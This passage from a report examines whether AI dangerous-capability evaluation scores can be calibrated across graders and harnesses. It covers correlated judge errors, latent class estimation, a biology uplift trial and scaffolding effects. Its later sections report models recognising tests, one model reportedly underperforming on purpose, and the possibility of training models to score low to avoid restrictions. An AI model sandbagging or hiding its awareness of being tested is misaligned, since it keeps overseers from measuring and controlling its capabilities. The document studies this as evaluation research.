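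*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how far nine language models make the same mistakes when they judge the same items. On 1,000 items with known answers, all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

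k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2.

Suppose the errors of nine evaluators have the same correlation and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 3.3 points. With the correlation, it is 6.8, and adding more evaluators could not bring it below 6.3. The organiser would not see this in the results, because the error that all nine share does not make their scores differ. The organiser would observe a spread of about 7.8 points, divide by the square root of 9 and report a standard error of 2.6. Without an answer key, the 51 items that every judge got wrong would also have looked like some of the most certain.

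Human experts' labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who treats human labels as the truth measures how often a grader agrees with the annotator, not how often it is right. The paper gives a correction, but it requires the humans' error rates and assumes that human and automatic errors are independent for items with the same true answer.

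Medical statisticians have studied how an imperfect reference test affects the measured accuracy of other tests. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues simulated patients, half of them infected. Their reference test detected 65% of infections and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people. Another test correctly cleared 90% of healthy people. If an analyst assumes that the reference is perfect, infected patients it missed count as healthy, and the other test is charged with a false alarm for each one it catches. When the two tests err independently, the second test then appears to clear only about 76% of healthy people. Similarly, experts who wrongly reject unusual but workable plans would make a better grader that accepts them look too lenient.

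### Fixing the scale by convention

Evaluators could avoid the search for a true value by agreeing on one, as WHO does for its international units. They could define a model's level as its score in a particular version of a reference harness. They could also freeze two reference models and assign them 0 and 100. An evaluator who measures both references and a new model would then report:

level = 100 × (new model's reading − lower reference's reading) / (upper reference's reading − lower reference's reading)

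This works because the subtraction removes a constant bias and the division removes a proportional one. In the invented example from the first section, one evaluator adds 5 points to every score and the other records four-fifths of the true level. For models at 10, 50 and 90, the first records 15, 55 and 95, and the second records 8, 40 and 72. With the outer two models as references, both evaluators give the middle one a level of 50, without anyone knowing a true level. The method fails if an evaluator's scores don't rise linearly with the true level, or if the harness affects the new model differently from the references.

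A conventional value, such as Rockwell hardness, is exact by definition, but evaluators may still choose a poor convention. ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses would each give GPT-6 Astra a well-defined level, but the two levels would differ greatly. A convention also does not identify the point on the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

Kalaitzidis's warning applies most directly to values set by convention. Developers can train their models on tasks like those in a reference harness, whereas a steel bar does not change when engineers agree on a hardness test. Developers can also train a model to do badly on such tasks if a high score would bring restrictions. The organiser would have to keep some tasks secret, replace them from time to time, and show that the replacements had not shifted the scale.

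### Estimating errors without a gold standard

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can sometimes be used to estimate each other's error rates. The method requires giving both tests to the same people, in two populations with different rates of the disease. For AI evaluations, the tests could be two automatic graders, and the populations could be laboratory plans from a weak model and from a strong one.

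A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of feasible plans that it accepts, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of infeasible plans that it rejects. Each grader has one of each, and each model produces an unknown share of feasible plans, which makes six unknowns. For every plan there are four possible outcomes, since both graders accept it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 100%, so three of them are free to vary for each model. Two models therefore give six equations. If p is the share of feasible plans, the equation for the first outcome is:

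share that both accept = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

The first term covers feasible plans that both graders accept, and the second covers infeasible plans that both wrongly accept. The other outcomes have similar equations.

Suppose both graders have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and 20% of the weak model's plans and 70% of the strong model's are feasible. If the graders' errors are independent, both accept 16% of the weak model's plans and 46% of the strong model's. An analyst who sees only the outcomes can solve the six equations to recover all six true values. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which feasible and infeasible plans are swapped, which the analyst rules out by assuming that each grader is more likely to accept a feasible plan than an infeasible one.

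*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) relies on the same assumption to estimate the errors of one model from its repeated ratings. The assumption is weak enough that a model that accepted 78.6% of wrong answers still satisfied it. A majority vote over nine independent ratings from that model would accept even more wrong answers, about 97%.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three requirements for the Hui-Walter method. The condition being tested for must be more common in one population than in the other. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. Among subjects with the same true status, one test's result must not help predict the other's.

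Language-model graders are likely to break the last condition, because they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose each grader in the example still accepts 20% of infeasible plans, but both now tend to accept the same ones, such as well-written plans that name only a generic DNA vector. Both then accept 12% of infeasible plans instead of 4%. An analyst who assumes independence gets these estimates:

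| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible plans that each grader accepts | 20% | 7% |
| Feasible plans from the weak model | 20% | 35% |
| Feasible plans from the strong model | 70% | 75% |

The method makes the graders look much better than they are, and it overstates the weak model's result by 15 points and the strong model's by 5. It has therefore introduced a bias that varies across the range of scores. The wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the results.

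Graders may also violate the second condition. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so an evaluator cannot generally assume that error rates measured on one agent apply to another. For instance, a grader might be more lenient with a strong model because that model writes more fluently. The proposed protocol corrects a score only where the calibration data cover the agent under test, and otherwise reports a range of possible values. It has not yet been tried on real agent evaluations.

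With more tests, an analyst can allow for shared errors. Keddie and colleagues simulated four tests resembling blood tests, which tended to err together, and a fifth resembling growing the bacterium in a dish. Assuming independence gave biased estimates. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it seems unlikely, because the more general model loses little precision. But according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the analyst has to know which tests are dependent, ideally from understanding how they work. Several language-model graders are like the four blood tests, and the equivalent of growing the bacterium might be a laboratory that carries out a sample of harmless plans.

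Even when all the conditions hold, the method estimates whatever hidden property the graders all respond to. If they all respond to how professional a plan looks, it will accurately estimate the share of plans that look professional.

### Anchoring a score to a laboratory trial

The remaining route is to observe what people achieve with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Researchers randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety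 and basic AI training. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

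Other outcomes looked somewhat better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they added an analysis of all five tasks combined and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

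To anchor a cheaper test, researchers would run the same models through both the test and a trial, and work out which score corresponds to which effect on people. This trial provides at most one pairing of score and effect, and an imprecise one. The effect also can't be assigned to a single model, because participants could switch between models and had more to choose from once GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the study. An organiser who wanted an assigned value for one frozen reference model would have to give every participant only that model.

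A precise estimate would require a large trial. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded, the trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Estimating a second point on the curve would take another trial of similar size. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured an easier outcome, such as growing cells or reaching an intermediate step, but those outcomes are further from the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent.

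The curve would also depend on the user. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, while novices may do neither. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. A score anchored to these novices would not measure how much the same model could help a trained biologist, or a novice with purpose-built software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

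A trial like this could still expose a badly misleading test. This result would be strong evidence against a cheap test that implied a model would make novices five times as likely to complete the core sequence. But the result could not distinguish between the accuracy of a test that implied no effect and one that implied a doubling.

### What a certificate could state

What a certificate for a reference model could truthfully state depends on how the organiser assigned the value:

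| Route | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The order of models built to be clearly different, or how much hidden skill a method should recover | That ordinary models at the same level would get the same readings |
| Consensus | How a model compares with the average result of the participating evaluators | That the participants have no error in common |
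| Convention | A model's position on an agreed scale | Where on the scale danger begins |
| Hui-Walter estimation | The graders' error rates, if their errors are independent and the same for both models | That these conditions hold, or that the graders respond to the right property |
| Randomised trial | The effect of particular models on particular users and tasks, within a wide interval | The effect of later models, or on more skilled users |

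Today, a dangerous-capability reference could be given a precise number only by convention. To be accurate, its certificate would have to describe that number as a score in a named version of a harness, not as a level of danger. A company could use the score to compare evaluators, but to set a threshold on the same scale it would also need evidence from trials or real incidents about what models with that score enable people to do.

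## Whether a correction found on reference models holds for a new one

A reference model with an agreed value can put two evaluators' scores on one scale only if each harness affects the reference and the model under test in the same way. Suppose ordinary models score 10 points lower in harness B than in harness A, but the reference model scores only 2 points lower. An organiser who calibrates B on the reference adds 2 points to every score from B. A new model that scores 60 in A and 50 in B is corrected to 52, which is still 8 points below its score in A. If the reference had scored 25 points lower in B, the correction would have given the new model 75, which is 15 points above its score in A.

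The reference model's scores would not reveal either error, because the correction makes them the same in both harnesses. Laboratories find non-commutable materials by checking whether instruments agree on patients' samples after recalibration. The equivalent for AI is to check whether harnesses agree on ordinary models after the correction.

### Six models in four harnesses

The most direct evidence comes from a study of safety tests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models from six companies, in their versions of February 2026, through four set-ups:

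- **Direct:** the model answers the question in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model works in a loop of up to five steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions and answers each in a separate call. A last call combines these answers, with the original question in view.

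The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ supplied 800 and TruthfulQA 817. Another 500 prompts, from XSTest and the similar OR-Bench, tested whether models refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. The last 500 questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Gringras put all 2,617 questions to six models in four set-ups, which produced 62,808 responses, and analysed 60,112 of them. He publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis beforehand, but later added one model and the sycophancy test. The questions he had first chosen for sycophancy turned out to test something else.

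Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in multi-agent and 68.6% in map-reduce. An organiser who saw only these averages might add 7.3 points to every map-reduce score. The sycophancy results show what could go wrong. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion, for the five models with usable data:

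| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

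Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so on the same questions. Each score uses about 500 questions, so chance cannot explain changes this large. Suppose an organiser had treated four of these models as references and used their average change to correct the fifth model's map-reduce score. When each model takes a turn as the fifth, this correction increases the average error from 8.9 to 11.0 points.

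A correction that varied with the map-reduce score would not have worked either. Four of the five models scored between 29.8% and 33.4% in map-reduce, but their direct scores ranged from 11.0% to 49.0%. A new model with a map-reduce score of 32% could therefore have a direct score almost anywhere between 11.0% and 49.0%.

The other two harnesses lowered scores much less. Averaged over the benchmarks, ReAct changed no model's score by more than 2.8 points and multi-agent changed none by more than 3.9, so an evaluator could nearly do without a correction. But some effects on individual benchmarks were large. GPT-5.2, for example, lost 11.9 points on BBQ in the multi-agent harness.

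### Lost answer options and a change of format

Much of the damage from map-reduce occurred because TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, and the models usually left out the answer options when they split a question into sub-questions. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs, and in 75 of them the original prompt contained signs of answer options. The first sub-question never contained any, the second did in three runs and the third in five. The model therefore answered open questions, and the last call had to match those answers to a list of options.

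Gringras then ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ again, adding the options to every sub-question:

| Model | Correct, direct | Correct, map-reduce | Correct, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

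The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may itself have helped. Even so, the repair made the harness's effect more uniform across models. Their losses ranged from 7.5 to 30.5 percentage points before the repair and from 1.5 to 10.5 after it. This supports Beauchamp and colleagues' preference for removing a bias at its source.

Answer format also changed scores when questions were not split. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the difference in grading may explain part of each gap.

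On sycophancy, the gap between formats was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus. Someone who used GPT-5.2 as the reference for converting scores from one format to the other would have been wrong about Opus by 30 points. The wording of instructions also had uneven effects. A harness instruction to review answers aggressively for bias lowered Opus's score on BBQ by 2.3 points and Mistral's by 22.0. Li and colleagues found interactions of this kind in smaller models.

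Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each model in each configuration. His evidence shows that a correction can fail badly, but not how often corrections would fail in tests of dangerous capabilities. He measured what he calls proxy safety properties, such as bias and sycophancy, and deliberately left out cyber attacks and biological weapons. These properties are behavioral tendencies, and a harness might affect skills differently. The map-reduce harness also reduced scores by an unusually large amount. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lowered the score by 28 points, while a version from the LangChain software package, which includes the original question at every step, lowered it by 4.

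Gringras built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and the software may favour Opus in ways he did not notice. Without Opus, the average loss in map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. He asks for an independent team to repeat the study using software built with another model. Some of his figures have also changed since his first account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which gave the format gap on BBQ as 16.2 points, while the paper gives 4.8. The sycophancy scores of Opus and Llama 4 are the same in both.

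### Why a frontier model may differ from a frozen reference

Gringras compared models of roughly the same generation. A calibration round would apply a correction from older models to a newer one, so the correction could fail for additional reasons.

Newer models can work on a task for longer, so a correction found on older reference models may miss the effect of a token budget. A larger budget barely helped the weak models in the government institutes' cyber exercise, but GPT-5.5 was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, according to its system card, the document OpenAI published with the model's test results. If two evaluators use different budgets, a reference model that stops early may get the same score from both. The organiser would then conclude that no correction was needed, and the evaluator with the smaller budget would underestimate the new model. The cyber exercise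 and GPT-5.5 findings come from different tests, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure its size.

Developers may also train a model to work in a particular harness, and an older reference model would not have had that training. Even without such training, evaluators may fit a harness to the new model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Such a guide could improve the new model's score without changing the reference model's.

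Contamination can also make a new model differ from the references. The new model may have been trained on published tasks or their answers, whereas a reference frozen before publication cannot have been. If one evaluator uses published tasks and another uses private ones of the same difficulty, the reference will score the same on both. The new model may score higher on the published tasks because it was trained on them. But with web search, even an old reference can look up answers.

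The new model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50%. The model showed this awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples without the incentive. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

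GPT-5.5 therefore noticed it was being tested more often than its predecessors did, but Apollo Research did not find that the model lowered its scores in response. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, since *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its findings, reports evidence that the model strategically underperformed.

Such behaviour would make calibration fail if harnesses differ in how artificial they look. Suppose a new model can solve 80% of tasks, but in harness A it recognises the test half the time and then fails on purpose. It scores 40% in A and 80% in a more realistic harness B. A reference model that never recognises the test scores the same in both, so calibrating on it would not remove the 40-point gap.

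Evaluators cannot reliably tell when this is happening, because they mostly depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have been less aware of being tested, or only less open about it. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. Both findings concern model behaviour, and neither shows that a model hid a dangerous skill.

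### Keeping references available and up to date

An organiser may be unable to keep a reference model unchanged, because hosted models can change under the same name or be withdrawn. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. He found the error in his records, but an evaluator who checked only the label would have calibrated on the wrong model.

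Open-weight models avoid this problem, but within a year or two a frozen copy may be far weaker than the models evaluators most need to test. Developers could help by keeping old versions of their best models running for evaluators, or by depositing the weights with a government institute under suitable security.

Supporters of calibration would replace the reference models regularly, running the old and new ones together for at least one round. METR's re-run of earlier models in January 2026, which OpenAI's playbook cites as good practice, is a partial precedent, since METR was changing the test rather than the models.

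Each replacement adds some error. If every link between an old and a new reference has an independent standard error of 2 points, nine replacements in a row give a standard error of 2 × √9, or 6 points. The link also depends on the harness affecting both references alike. If a harness cuts off only the newer reference's long runs, the organiser may mistake the lost points for lower capability and assign the new reference too low a value.

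### Several references and an honest margin

Supporters also propose using several references from different developers and at different levels. This reduces the influence of any one unusual reference, but it cannot remove what is unusual about the new model. Suppose the gap between two harnesses varies from model to model with a standard deviation of s. If the organiser averages the gap over k references and uses it to correct a new model, the typical error is:

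s × √(1 + 1/k)

With s at 5 points, the typical error is 7.1 points with one reference, 5.5 with five and 5.1 with twenty, and it stays above 5 however many references are used.

The greater benefit of having several references is that they show how large s is. The organiser can then report a range for the new model, using a multiplier t that is larger when there are few references:

correction = average gap ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

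For a 95% range with five references, t is about 2.8. In Gringras's sycophancy results, the change from direct to ReAct has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the five models, which gives a margin of about 11 points. For map-reduce, the standard deviation is 12.9 points and the margin is 39. Publishing these margins would show evaluators that they can roughly convert scores from ReAct but not from map-reduce. An organiser with only one reference could not calculate either margin.

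The formula assumes that the new model is like another draw from the same group as the references. A frontier model may not fit that assumption if it has longer runs, different training or greater awareness of being tested. Including the same developer's previous model among the references would probably help, but Gringras tested only one model per company, so his results cannot show by how much.

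### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would apply corrections from older models to newer ones. In one possible design, four teams each build a harness for the same 100 private tasks with known answers. They run 12 reference models and 12 models released later. Both groups include models from several developers with a range of capability, and the tasks are chosen so that few models score near 0% or 100%. Each model attempts each task ten times in each harness.

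That makes 96,000 runs, which would cost at most about $200,000 at Kassianik and colleagues' usual limit of $2.10 per run. Long cyber tasks would cost more. With 1,000 runs per score, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of at most 2.2 points from random variation between runs.

The organiser picks one harness as the standard and uses only the 12 reference models to work out a correction for each of the other three. The organiser then applies these corrections to the 12 newer models and measures how far each corrected score is from the same model's score in the standard harness. The experiment doesn't require knowing any model's true capability, because it tests only whether the corrections make the harnesses agree.

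The organiser should decide in advance what counts as failure. A reasonable rule would be that a correction works if it at least halves the average gap for the newer models and leaves no more than one of the 12 over 5 points from the standard. As a control, the organiser would also leave out each reference in turn and predict its score from the other eleven. The possible results have different implications:

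| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Corrections work for references and newer models | Calibration is justified for these harnesses and similar tasks |
| Corrections fail in one harness only | That harness needs repair or should not be calibrated this way |
| Corrections work for references but fail for newer models in most harnesses | References age too fast to calibrate tests of frontier models |
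| Corrections fail even among the references in most harnesses | Each model responds to harnesses too differently for any shared correction |

Either of the last two results would count heavily against calibration. Evaluators would then have to run each important model in several harnesses, as Gringras recommends.

Extra runs could help explain a failure. Adding a set of published tasks would show whether newer models gain more from them than the references do. Running one harness in two versions, one openly a test and the other resembling ordinary work, would show whether newer models do worse when they can recognise a test. Raising the budget in one harness would show whether the original limit had held back only the newer models.

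Even if all 12 newer models came within 5 points in one harness, the failure rate among similar models could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 10% would take about 30 newer models, all within 5 points.
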